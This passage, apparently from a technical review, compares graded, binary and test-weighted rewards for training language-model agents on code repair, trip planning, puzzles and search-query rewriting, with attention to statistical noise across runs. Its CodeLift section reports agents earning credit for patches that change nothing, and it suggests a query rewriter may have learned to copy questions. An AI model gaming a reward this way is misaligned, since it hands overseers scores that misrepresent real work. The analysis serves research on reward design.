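| Questions | 1.5 billion | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Questions | 3 billion | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| Questions | 7 billion | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

On the trips, the fine and success-only rewards finished 0.7, 0.4 and 1.9 points apart at the three model sizes. These gaps are too small to mean much, because with 1,000 queries, two equally good models would differ by about four points or more one time in twenty. The schedule came first at the two smaller sizes and last at the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and that larger ones do better with the fine reward throughout training. The best evidence for this is the 5.8-point gap between the schedule and the fine reward at 7 billion parameters, but Wu and colleagues give one score per reward,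 without the spread between repeated runs.

For the smallest model, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of reward. With the coarse reward, switching from GRPO to DAPO, which discards groups of responses that all receive the same reward, raised the success rate from 30.1% to 36.9%. At 7 billion parameters, with the fine reward, the same switch lowered it from 62.8% to 58.4%.

The question-answering scores are harder to interpret, because I can see no pattern in them that depends on how finely the reward is graded. The largest model got worse at answering questions when it trained on trips with the fine reward, which the team attributes to overfitting on a reward that is too detailed, but the success-only reward also lowered this model's score. At 1.5 billion parameters, the fine reward did better than the success-only one. The schedule had the lowest score at the smallest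 size and the highest at the middle one.

### The same task without a head start

Every model in that study had first learned from successful trips, so the results don't show how grading affects a model that never succeeds. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already trained models on TravelPlanner without that step. They used the same three levels of grading and devised the schedule that Wu and colleagues later adapted. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 180 queries for 500 steps, with five runs per reward. The table shows average success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

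| Model size | Before | Fine | Coarse | Success-only | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0% | 39.9 ± 4.3% | 13.3 ± 23.2% | 0.0% | 27.1 ± 12.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.6% | 42.3 ± 8.0% | 44.1 ± 9.4% | 44.3 ± 14.1% | 47.0 ± 6.9% |

Whether the smaller model learned at all depended on how the reward was graded. All five success-only runs collapsed, and so did three of the five runs with the coarse reward. The larger model learned from every reward, and the differences between its averages were not statistically significant. It started with a success rate of only 0.6%, at which fewer than 5% of groups of eight would contain a success, so a model can apparently start learning from very few successes.

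In the later study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had first imitated successful trips reached 33.8% with the success-only reward, while the earlier study's 8-billion-parameter model, without that preparation, scored zero. But the studies also differ in their model families, training queries and answer format. Zhu and colleagues required the agent to write its plan as a structured data file and gave no reward for an invalid file, even under the fine reward. Wu and colleagues let the agent write ordinary text, which another model converted.

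The file format may explain much of the collapse. Neither the untrained 8-billion-parameter model nor the models from the success-only runs produced any valid plans on the test. The fine reward could help only if the model sometimes wrote a valid file during training, in which case it gave credit for the correct parts of the plan. A short phase of imitation might have taught the format just as well.

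Even averages over five runs were uncertain by 7 to 14 points either way, as the last row of the table shows. Gaps of one or two points between single scores in the later study are therefore very weak evidence about the rewards.

### Starting graded and ending binary

In a schedule like this one, the graded reward is meant to help the model reach its first full successes, and the binary reward then stops it from converging on partial ones.

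The switch matters because near misses can take most of the credit in a group that contains a full success. Suppose that of 16 programs, one passes every test, seven pass 90% of the tests and eight pass half. These are the GRPO advantages:

| Program | Pass-rate reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1.41 | 3.87 |
| Passes 90% | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| Passes 50% | −0.99 | −0.26 |

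With the pass-rate reward, the seven near misses have a combined advantage of 6.5, compared with 1.4 for the one correct program. The binary reward makes only the correct program more likely.

*RL Grokking Recipe* tested such a schedule on a model that started with no successes. Its benchmark, DELTA, contains families of synthetic programming problems, some based on the puzzle game Manufactoria. In these, the program is given a strip of coloured tape and must accept or reject it. It can read and remove colours from the front of the strip and add colours to the end. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it. In the family they studied most closely, the program must accept strips that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

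They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 742 of these problems. Before training, it had a pass@128 of 0%. At each step, it wrote 16 programs for each of 48 problems. The rewards led to very different outcomes:

- With the binary reward alone, training stalled.
- With the pass-rate reward alone, the average pass rate rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
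- With the pass-rate reward first and the binary reward afterwards, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

The long plateau makes sense given how rare successes were. At a success rate of 0.01%, 768 programs per step would yield about one correct program every 13 steps; at 0.1%, about three every four steps. Each success makes the next one slightly more likely, so progress is invisible at first and then very fast. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed a similar plateau and jump.

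A plateau like this can also occur without a warm-up. On another DELTA task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model could already solve a few problems, and the researchers used the binary reward from the start. The success rate stayed close to zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%.

The schedule has limits. On a harder Manufactoria family, the pass rate rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program, so a binary phase would have had no successes to reinforce. The schedule may also switch too early or pass through a reward that doesn't work. In the trip-planning runs of Zhu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse with the schedule than with the fine reward throughout. After 100 steps, the schedule switched to the coarse reward, which had made most runs collapse when used from the start.

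### Why ordinary code training is different

In Li and colleagues' code experiments, a similar schedule reached the same final performance as the binary reward alone. The most obvious difference is that their models could already solve many of the training problems, so they didn't need the warm-up to start earning the binary reward.

This can't be the whole explanation, because their training set also contained 774 problems that neither the binary nor the pass-rate run solved. On these, the model was in much the same position as the DELTA model at the start. But the Manufactoria problems belong to one family, and a program that solves one contains most of the method for the others, so a single lucky success can raise the success rate on all 742. The unsolved problems in ordinary code training probably need many different ideas, so solving one does little to help with the rest.

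DELTA also gave the model much more concentrated practice on the same idea. During the plateau alone, the model went through its 742 closely related problems about 29 times, while each problem in the code experiments came up about 14 times in the whole run. DELTA similarly argues that in large mixed training sets, a hard problem comes up too rarely for the model to find and reinforce a solution.

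A third difference may be the language. A model that has never seen a programming language has to learn to write valid programs in it, and a pass-rate reward can teach that before the model solves any problem. Models trained on Python problems already know Python. DELTA doesn't include a run with a reward for valid programs alone, which would show how much of the warm-up's benefit came from learning to write them.

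The DELTA result supports the claim that a graded warm-up can raise final performance when the model almost never fully succeeds, partial credit leads it to a few full successes, and the model learns something from those successes that it also needs for the other problems.

### Easier problems in place of partial credit

Another way to get a first success, besides partial credit, is to change the training problems, as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) did in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found the path, and training with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, made no progress.

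Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two methods that reward individual reasoning steps. To score a step, these methods complete the answer several times each from just before and just after it, then compare the success rates. If no completion succeeds, every step scores zero, so these rewards gave the model no more to learn from than the binary one. One of the methods allows a second model to write the completions. With second models that solved 65% or 85% of the problems, more than half the steps received a non-zero score, but the model in training still failed and often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second model worked too differently from the one in training.

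Adding easier problems worked where these methods had failed. When half the training problems were smaller stars, with five branches of five points, the model also learned to solve the large stars, using the same algorithm and the plain right-or-wrong reward. A model trained only on the smaller stars solved about 65% of the large ones.

The easier problems had to be the right kind. When they had two branches of five points each, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, and when they had five branches of two points each, it learned to look the answer up directly. Neither method works on a large star, and in both cases the model solved only the easy half of its training set. Mixing all three easier types with the hard one worked, so a team may not need to know in advance which type will help.

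This is good evidence that easier problems can replace partial credit, but it isn't a fair test of graded rewards in general. Both step-scoring methods derive their scores from full successes, whereas a pass rate can be above zero even when no program is fully correct. The researchers did not try a reward like that, such as the share of the path that is correct. It might not have helped much here, since a path along the wrong branch shares only the centre with the correct path. The researchers also tested only one model on one kind of puzzle.

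A second test in DELTA replaced the warm-up with training on basic Manufactoria problems, followed by one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model learned the target family almost completely after training on the intermediate family about recognising patterns in the tape, but made little progress after training on the one that treated the colours as digits and compared numbers. The researchers regard a graded warm-up as more widely useful because it doesn't depend on finding a related family.

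The trip-planning study adds a case with more realistic tasks. Wu and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 queries of different difficulty, using the schedule each time:

| Training queries | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Easy only | 45.3% |
| Medium only | 41.1% |
| Hard only | 25.9% |
| Mixed | 49.9% |

Training on the mixed set scored 24 points higher than training on the hard set, while scores under the four rewards differed by at most 3.3 points at this model size. The run on hard queries also began with the fine reward, so partial credit did not make up for the lack of easy queries. Some of the gap is probably because the test includes easy and medium queries, which were absent from this run's training.

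*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains mathematically why mixtures work. When difficulty rises in small steps, a model that improves at one level starts to succeed at the next more often than by luck, while the easier level still provides a strong signal. It can then move from level to level without long pauses. When the levels are far apart, the model has to master one almost perfectly before it earns any reward at the next, which produces a long plateau and then a sudden jump. An ordinary set of programming problems varies widely in difficulty, so it may already contain many of the small steps that partial credit would otherwise have to supply.

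### Learning from a stronger model first

A better starting point can also change the result when the model has early successes. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a binary reward, either directly or after distillation. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to each next token. Here the smaller model learned first from the teacher's answers, then from the teacher's probabilities for the smaller model's own answers.

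The teacher had 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, the team split the problems in half. They used the first half to train the teacher with the binary reward and then to distil it, and kept the second half for training the smaller model with the binary reward. The scores are averages over 16 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Score |
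|---|---|
| Binary reward, no distillation | 75.9% |
| The same, with about four times the compute | 76.1% |
| Distillation on the first half | 75.4% |
| Distillation, then binary reward on the second half | 78.5% |
| Distillation, then binary reward on the first half again | 75.7% |

Distillation alone brought the model to about the same score as direct training with the binary reward. Four times the compute raised the directly trained model's score by 0.2 points, while training on new problems with the same kind of reward raised the distilled model's score by 3.1 points. A model's current success rate therefore doesn't fully determine how much it can still improve with a binary reward.

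The standard errors are about 0.9 points and account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between training runs, so the 2.6-point advantage over direct training is only suggestive on its own. A 14-billion-parameter teacher gave nearly the same result, 78.7%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Most of the distilled model's gain seems to have come from the help of a larger model, as it did not get more problems with known answers. When Sang and colleagues used all the problems to train and distil the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the smaller model reached 79.3% without any reinforcement learning of its own. With a teacher of its own size, also trained with the binary reward, it reached only 76.5%. It also reached 76.5% when it first imitated verified correct answers and then trained with the binary reward.

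Distillation gives very fine-grained feedback, since the teacher's probabilities provide a signal at every token, but this did not help when the teacher had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Distilling the 8-billion-parameter model at that stage gave 71.5%, over four points below direct training with the binary reward. The order was the same on programming problems with other models. On HumanEval, direct training scored 87.9%, distillation from a teacher without reinforcement learning 87.5%, and distillation from a teacher with it 91.2%.

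## Whether partial credit points towards full success

A graded warm-up can lead a weak model to its first full successes only if attempts with higher partial scores are closer to succeeding. Partial scores contain some information about quality. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, failed attempts passed 52% to 66% of the test cases on average, and the stronger agents' failures passed more than the weaker agents'. But GRPO and RLOO compare attempts by the same model at the same task, where the score can be less reliable. In the code experiments of Li and colleagues, programs with the wrong approach often had higher pass rates than programs that needed a small correction, and updates based on the pass rate barely moved the model towards a correct solution.

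The pass rate seems to violate the alignment condition, but a better partial score might satisfy it. Xu and colleagues make the most thorough attempt to build such a score in *CodeLift*, where they train agents to repair software.

### Three faults of the pass rate

The agent receives a bug report or change request, edits the project over many turns and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check the patch. They include new tests, which fail on the original code and check the requested change, and old tests, which already pass and check that the patch hasn't broken anything.

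The pass rate counts all these tests equally, which distorts it in three ways. Fixing a function with many tests earns more than fixing a function with only one. Old tests usually far outnumber new ones, so most of the reward is for preserving existing behavior. And because most tests are easy enough that nearly every patch passes them, progress on the hard ones hardly changes the score.

An issue from pandas, a Python library for data tables, shows the first fault. A correct patch had to add warnings to three internal classes, hide the classes from users and keep an existing function working. Three tests checked the warnings, one checked the hiding and one checked the function, and four more passed whatever the agent did. One patch only added the warnings and passed seven of the nine tests. Another did only the other two jobs and passed six. The pass rate was therefore higher for the patch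 that did one job than for the patch that did two.

### Why doing nothing paid

The second fault did the most damage. Suppose an issue has 95 old tests and five new ones. An agent that changes nothing gets a reward of 0.95. A perfect patch gets 1.00, only 0.05 more, and a patch that breaks 20 old tests gets at most 0.80.

Xu and colleagues measured this imbalance on real patches. The average drop in pass rate from patches that broke more functions than they fixed was 3.71 times the average gain from patches that fixed more than they broke. If every edit led to either the average gain or the average drop, editing would raise the pass rate on average only if more than 79% of edits helped.

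Training on the raw pass rate soon made the agent worse than before training, and the researchers stopped the run at step 50. By then, 58.3% of the positive credit was going to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Such a patch earns positive credit when other attempts in its group break something and bring the group's average down. The 58.3% comes from the last few steps of the run, so it is better evidence of what happened during the collapse than of what started it. But a shortage of informative groups can't have been the cause, because the pass rate distinguished between patches in many groups where the binary reward did not.

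One simple fix is to reward the balanced pass rate, 2fp/(f + p), which is the harmonic mean of f, the share of new tests that a patch passes, and p, the share of old tests that it passes. An agent that changes nothing now gets 0, because f is 0. Training with this reward did not collapse, but the trained agent scored 34.45% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, compared with 34.63% for the binary reward.

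### Weighting tests by difficulty

Two earlier methods addressed the third fault, easy tests outnumbering hard ones. Both came from contest programming, where there are no old tests to protect. The first was the difficulty-weighted reward in *MiMo*, which was meant to help the model learn from hard problems. The only evidence for the reward itself was a chart comparing its strict and soft versions with ordinary training. The finished model did well, scoring 57.8% on a version of LiveCodeBench, but its training differed from its rivals' in many other ways.

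The idea did not work when others tried it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a reward modelled on it finished slightly below the binary reward. Xu and colleagues adapted it to software repair with fixed weights of 1, 2 and 3, but that run also declined and ended at step 50. Fixed weights of this size can't correct a large imbalance. Even if each new test counted three times as much as each old one, five new tests among 100 would make up only 14% of the reward. *CodeMidas* (2026) trained a later model in the MiMo family on 5,545 coding tasks with a binary reward.

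The second method is VeRPO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary*. It recalculates the weights for every group of attempts. The researchers found that on 53% of their training problems, more than nine tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that the untrained model passed them over 80% of the time. Giving each easy test a lower weight isn't enough, because there are so many of them. VeRPO therefore also divides by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

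weight = exp(−2ρ) / (number of tests with a pass frequency near ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test. The count uses a smooth curve, so nearby values of ρ count in part. The paper gives an example with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

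| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Weights for difficulty and number | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Only the last reward gives a higher score to the program that made progress on the hard tests. But program B may not be closer to a full solution, since it also fails 50 easy tests.

Wang and colleagues combined these weights with a binary reward for full success. Compared with the binary reward alone, this raised the average score over six benchmarks by 1.3 points when the model wrote one program, and by 3.1 points when it could revise its program. The largest gain was on Codeforces problems, from 31.6% to 40.4%. Partial credit accounts for only part of that gain, because a version that rewarded only full success, but gave a larger reward for reaching it in fewer revisions, scored 34.7%.

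### Grouping tests that catch the same patches

CodeLift corrects all three faults with one calculation. It runs every test on every patch in the group, then merges tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches, and patches that pass exactly the same tests. Each merged test's weight is proportional to the share of distinct patches that fail it, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an issue asks for two features. Tests 1 to 4 are old, tests 5 to 7 check the first feature, and test 8 checks the second. The agent submits four patches:

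| Patch | Tests 1–2 | Tests 3–4 | Tests 5–7 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: changes nothing | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B: adds the first feature | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C: adds the second feature | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| D: adds both, breaks an old function | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Share of patches that fail | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

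Patch B passes tests 3 to 7 and gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Patch C also gets 0.6, although one test checks its feature and three check the other feature. Tests 1 and 2 no longer count, because every patch passes them. If a later patch failed them, they would regain some weight. Submitting more copies of patch A would not change the weights, because identical patches count once.

The next table compares four rewards on these patches. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used the third for software projects. This reward is the share of new tests passed, but drops to zero if any old test fails.

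| Patch | Pass rate | Balanced pass rate | New tests, zero if an old one fails | CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 |

The rewards disagree most about patch D. CodeLift ranks it first, while Mehta and colleagues' reward puts it level with doing nothing. Which ranking is right depends on how hard the broken function is to repair, and test results don't measure that. All four rewards give the full reward of 1 only to a patch that passes every test, so they differ only in how they rank failures.

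Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, and its scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, for example from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. These gains are over the model before this training, so we can't tell from them whether partial credit did better than a binary reward would have.

CodeLift's grouping has a weakness on hard issues. If all eight patches fail the tests for five different features, the method merges those tests into one group and gives it the largest weight. That group doesn't help distinguish the final patches, and because the weights add up to 1, its large weight shrinks the remaining differences between them.

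### What CodeLift gained

Xu and colleagues used RLOO to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,455 issues for 200 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 issues per step. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on 266 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro, which need more complex changes across several files. Some of the rewards also gave separate credit to edits made earlier in an attempt.

| Reward | Credit for earlier edits | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
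|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 26.00% | 43.52% | 12.17% | 27.00% |
| Binary | No | 34.63% | 50.36% | 16.54% | 34.16% |
| Balanced pass rate | No | 34.45% | 51.62% | 16.92% | 32.56% |
| Balanced pass rate | Yes | 35.55% | 51.60% | 19.36% | 35.79% |
| VeRPO, adapted | Yes | 34.45% | 49.43% | 19.50% | 36.62% |
| CodeLift | No | 35.83% | 51.37% | 19.88% | 36.69% |
| CodeLift | Yes | 38.30% | 55.84% | 20.16% | 36.84% |

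The full version of CodeLift came first in every column. On Verified, its lead over the binary reward grew from 3.7 points at pass@1 to 6.0 points at pass@8. In contest programming, by contrast, the raw pass rate fell further behind the binary reward as the number of attempts rose. The outside evidence on VeRPO is mixed. Its weights failed to beat the binary reward on Verified, but on Pro they worked almost as well as CodeLift's, trailing by about two issues at pass@1.

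CodeLift made 75.1% of groups informative on average, compared with 47.9% under the binary reward. The score itself produced this difference, since the binary reward made 48.1% of groups informative when the researchers applied it to the patches from CodeLift's run.

The study's main weakness is that it trained each method only once, with the same random seed. Xu and colleagues give a range of 2.1 to 5.3 points for the gain over the binary reward at pass@1 on Verified, but this range reflects only the choice of test issues, not variation between training runs. From step 180 onwards, the binary run's score on Verified varied between 30.4% and 35.0% across checkpoints, a wider range than the gap between the two methods, while CodeLift's stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%.

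A second experiment makes it less likely that chance explains the whole gain. With a different model and different training issues, CodeLift beat the binary reward at pass@4 on Verified by 2.2 points using RLOO and by 4.4 points using GRPO. At pass@1 on Pro, it was ahead by 1.7 points using RLOO and by 1.0 point using GRPO.

### Better scores or finer credit

Only one of CodeLift's two parts bears directly on whether partial credit points towards full success. The other concerns where in an attempt the credit goes. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the system saves a copy of the code and later scores it with the hidden tests and the same weights. If the test results changed, the edits up to that point get their own advantage, which is the copy's score minus the average final score of the other attempts.

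In one attempt at an issue from the NumPy library, the agent made a repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote it and passed only three. With the saved copy, the repair got an advantage of +0.14 and only the rewrite got −0.52, whereas every action in the attempt would otherwise have got −0.52.

Without this finer credit, the better score beat the binary reward by 1.2 points on Verified (about six issues) and 3.3 points on Pro (about nine). Adding the finer credit contributed another 2.5 points on Verified and 0.3 on Pro. But when the researchers added finer credit to the balanced pass rate, the gain was larger on Pro (2.4 points) than on Verified (1.1 points).

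I put little weight on this division of the gain. Over 210 batches of 512 attempts each, the CodeLift run contained only 1,047 stretches of earlier edits with an advantage of their own, or about one for every hundred attempts. That is very few to account for two thirds of the improvement on Verified, and differences between single training runs could explain some of it. The evidence that a better partial score leads to more complete repairs is therefore the smaller gain of one to three points.

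### Scores tied to the definition of success

Partial credit has done better where software can break full success into its logical parts. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write programs together with a proof that they are correct for every possible input. Each task includes a formal statement of what the program must do. A verifier turns this statement into separate conditions to prove, for example that the program never reads past the end of a list and that its result has the required property.

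The reward sorts these proof obligations into up to five kinds, such as required results, safety and termination. It averages the share proved within each kind, giving the most weight to required results, so a large number of easy safety checks can't dominate the score. The method fixes the number of obligations before the attempt begins, so the agent can't raise its score by adding trivial ones. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, which puts it far above any partial proof, so near misses get little credit once a group contains a complete proof.

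On programs in the language Dafny, the agent completed 66.1% of the test tasks before training, 71.0% after training with a binary reward, and 93.5% after training with this reward under otherwise identical settings. A second model that helped with the proofs contributed to the 93.5%, but the agent still reached 88.7% without it. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 62, so the test probably had only 62 tasks, which would make the gap between the two rewards 14 tasks. That gap is still much larger than any gain from repaired pass rates.

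A team can also check in advance whether its partial score predicts success. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) did this with three scores for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The first counted visible changes, such as clicks and edited forms. The second was a language model's judgment of progress, based on what the agent could see. The third checked the website's underlying data for the facts that the task should have made true. It was the most accurate, and attempts that scored 0.7 on it succeeded about 70% of the time.

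Such a check takes little compute compared with a training run, but it can miss the problem that Li and colleagues found. A score may predict success well across many tasks because easy tasks have both high scores and high success rates. It could still rank attempts at the same task wrongly, and GRPO learns from that ranking.

### Expert rubrics for search queries

An experiment outside programming separates the number of informative groups from the quality of the score. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. A fixed search system then looked for passages containing the answer.

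The binary reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared among the top results. A stepped reward gave more credit for finding more of the relevant material. A more finely graded reward depended on how many of the top three passages contained the answer and how high they ranked. The researchers multiplied this last reward by factors for keeping the question's words and names and for writing a clean query.

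The last reward added a rubric. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The team turned these explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning, keeping the important names, being specific and being well formed. During training, a language model scored each rewritten question from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The table shows how often the search found the answer for 9,000 test questions, using whichever of three rubric weights worked best for the top three results.

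| Method | Informative groups | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Stepped reward | 17.5% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Graded retrieval reward and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The graded retrieval reward raised the share of informative groups from 6.5% to 41.4%, but the search worked no better than with the original questions. The rubric made only another 3% of groups informative, yet it brought the first real improvement. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward needs enough detail to produce a learning signal and the right content to point that signal in a useful direction.

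The graded retrieval reward did beat the binary reward by four points on top-three retrieval, but it scored almost exactly the same as leaving the questions unchanged, and the average rank of the answer was the same. The model may have learned to copy the question, which would earn full marks for keeping its words and names. If so, this reward had much the same flaw as the raw pass rate in software repair, because it made changing nothing a safe choice.

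The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The researchers replaced flat groups with new ones in the graded runs but not in the binary run. They measured the share of informative groups on the untrained model, and they report a single run for each reward. Some of the rubric's benefit could come from the knowledge of the language model that applied it rather than from the experts' criteria.

Still, the model seems to have learned something general about writing queries from the rubric. When the researchers trained it for the top ten results and tested it on the top three, the model trained with the graded retrieval reward alone found the answer 69.0% of the time, worse than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric raised this to about 73.6% at all three weights.

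## Whether the experiments measured a ceiling at all

Most comparisons so far end after a fixed number of steps or passes through the data. If one reward has produced a better model by that point, it may have raised the ceiling, or it may only have brought the model closer to a ceiling that both rewards share. Stopping earlier or later can change which reward produces the better model.

### Two runs that cross

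Suppose two runs follow the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues, both with a starting pass rate of R0 = 0.20 and with B = 1. The formula then simplifies to

R(C) = 0.20 + (A − 0.20) · C / (C + Cmid)

Run one learns faster than run two (Cmid = 500 versus 2,000) but has a lower ceiling (A = 0.50 versus 0.60).

| Compute C | Run one | Run two |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
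| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 16,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

If a team stopped both runs at 2,000, run one would be four points ahead, although its ceiling is ten points lower than run two's. The slopes would show that run two was improving faster, but a table of final scores would not. Doubling the compute from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 2.7 points to run one and 6.7 to run two.

It is just as easy to mistake a difference in speed for a difference in ceiling. If both runs had a ceiling of 0.60 and differed only in Cmid, they would score 0.52 and 0.40 at 2,000. The 12-point gap would come entirely from speed, and 3 points would remain at 16,000.

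Learning curves crossed in real runs when Khatri and colleagues varied the batch size. Smaller batches performed better early on, but larger ones overtook them as compute grew.

### What a claim about the ceiling needs

To show that one reward has a higher ceiling than another, a study needs:

- curves that have levelled off, or a fitted value of A for each reward
- several training runs per reward, with different random seeds
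- equal compute for both rewards
- a measure of success that neither reward favours by construction
- pass@k as well as pass@1, since a reward can raise one without the other

A curve can flatten before it reaches its ceiling, as in *RL Grokking Recipe*, where a long plateau came before a sudden jump. A curve can also be flat on one test while rising on another. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the model was still improving on held-out problems of the kind it had trained on.

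Training runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. In Wu and colleagues' trip-planning study, training a 3-billion-parameter model took 176 GPU-hours with GRPO and 273 with ARPO, an algorithm that branches off extra attempts where the model is uncertain. A reward can also change how long the outputs are, and longer outputs take more compute.

A measure that favors neither reward is hard to find. A binary reward directly optimizes the rate of full success, and a medal reward optimizes something close to the medal count. Studies can address this by reporting both measures, because the evidence for a reward is stronger when agents trained with it score higher on the measure the other reward optimizes. For example, Zhou and colleagues' tiered agents won more golds than their gold-only agents.

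Scores also depend on the software that runs the agent. The 30-billion-parameter agent trained with tiered rewards won medals in six of 22 contests under the software used in its training. Under another program, AIDE, it won medals in three, the same as the untrained model. A difference between two rewards could also depend on the software.

The table shows how six of the comparisons fare. A dash marks a condition that the comparison does not clearly meet.

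| Comparison | Levelled off or fitted | Several seeds | Equal compute | Main measure favours | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code contests, Li and colleagues | By eye | – | Same number of programs | Binary | Up to 16 |
| Software repair, Xu and colleagues | By eye | – | Same number of attempts | Binary | Up to 8 |
| Medal contests, Zhou and colleagues | – | – | Same steps | Tiered | – |
| Trips after imitation, Wu and colleagues | – | – | Same passes through the data | Success-only | – |
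| Trips without imitation, Zhu and colleagues | – | Five | Same steps | Success-only | – |
| Sweet Spot Learning, Wu and colleagues | – | Three, smaller model only | – | Binary | – |

None of the experiments meets every condition. The code and software-repair studies come closest, but neither repeats its training runs. Xu and colleagues used eight evaluation seeds, which measure how much a finished model's answers vary but not how much results would vary between training runs. CodeLift also tested an average of 2.35 extra patches per attempt, though these tests ran on ordinary processors and required no extra output from the model.

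In the medal contests, the plotted curves for the tiered runs level off, but a claim about the ceiling also needs the gold-only curves. One of the trip-planning runs may have been near its limit. When Wu and colleagues doubled the training queries from 1,000 to 2,000, the success rate of the 3-billion-parameter model rose only from 49.9% to 50.8%. The reward in that run changed from graded to success-only during training, so the result doesn't show whether runs with the other rewards had levelled off.

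### How much repeated runs differ

Several groups have trained the same model on the same data with three different seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.45 points for GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In *QLPO* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, is the closest match to the pass-rate experiments. Its standard deviations at pass@1 were roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion.

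Averaging over several benchmarks hides some of the variation between runs. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. From one starting point, the standard deviation was 1.08 points for the average of all five benchmarks but 3.36 on one of them. From another starting point, the standard deviation of the average was 0.19. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and the true value could easily be several times larger.

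If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so chance alone produces a gap of more than 2.8 points one time in twenty. The largest pass@1 gap in the code experiments of Li and colleagues is 2.2 points, which chance could produce at that level of variation. A team would need roughly four runs per reward to detect a true difference of two points four times out of five, and about 16 to detect a difference of one point.

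Pass@k can vary even more. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO and tested it on AIME problems. Over three seeds, pass@1 ranged from 7.6% to 8.7%, and pass@256 from 43.3% to 47.8%.

The same experiment shows that results from a single seed can be misleading. The study's own method, which gives more credit to rare correct solutions, beat GRPO at pass@256 by 2.3 to 4.4 points on all three seeds. At pass@1, its lead was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. The main experiment used the seed with the one-point lead, so without the other two seeds the method would have seemed to improve pass@1 as well. The sign of the pass@1 difference changed between seeds even though both methods used the same seed in each pair.

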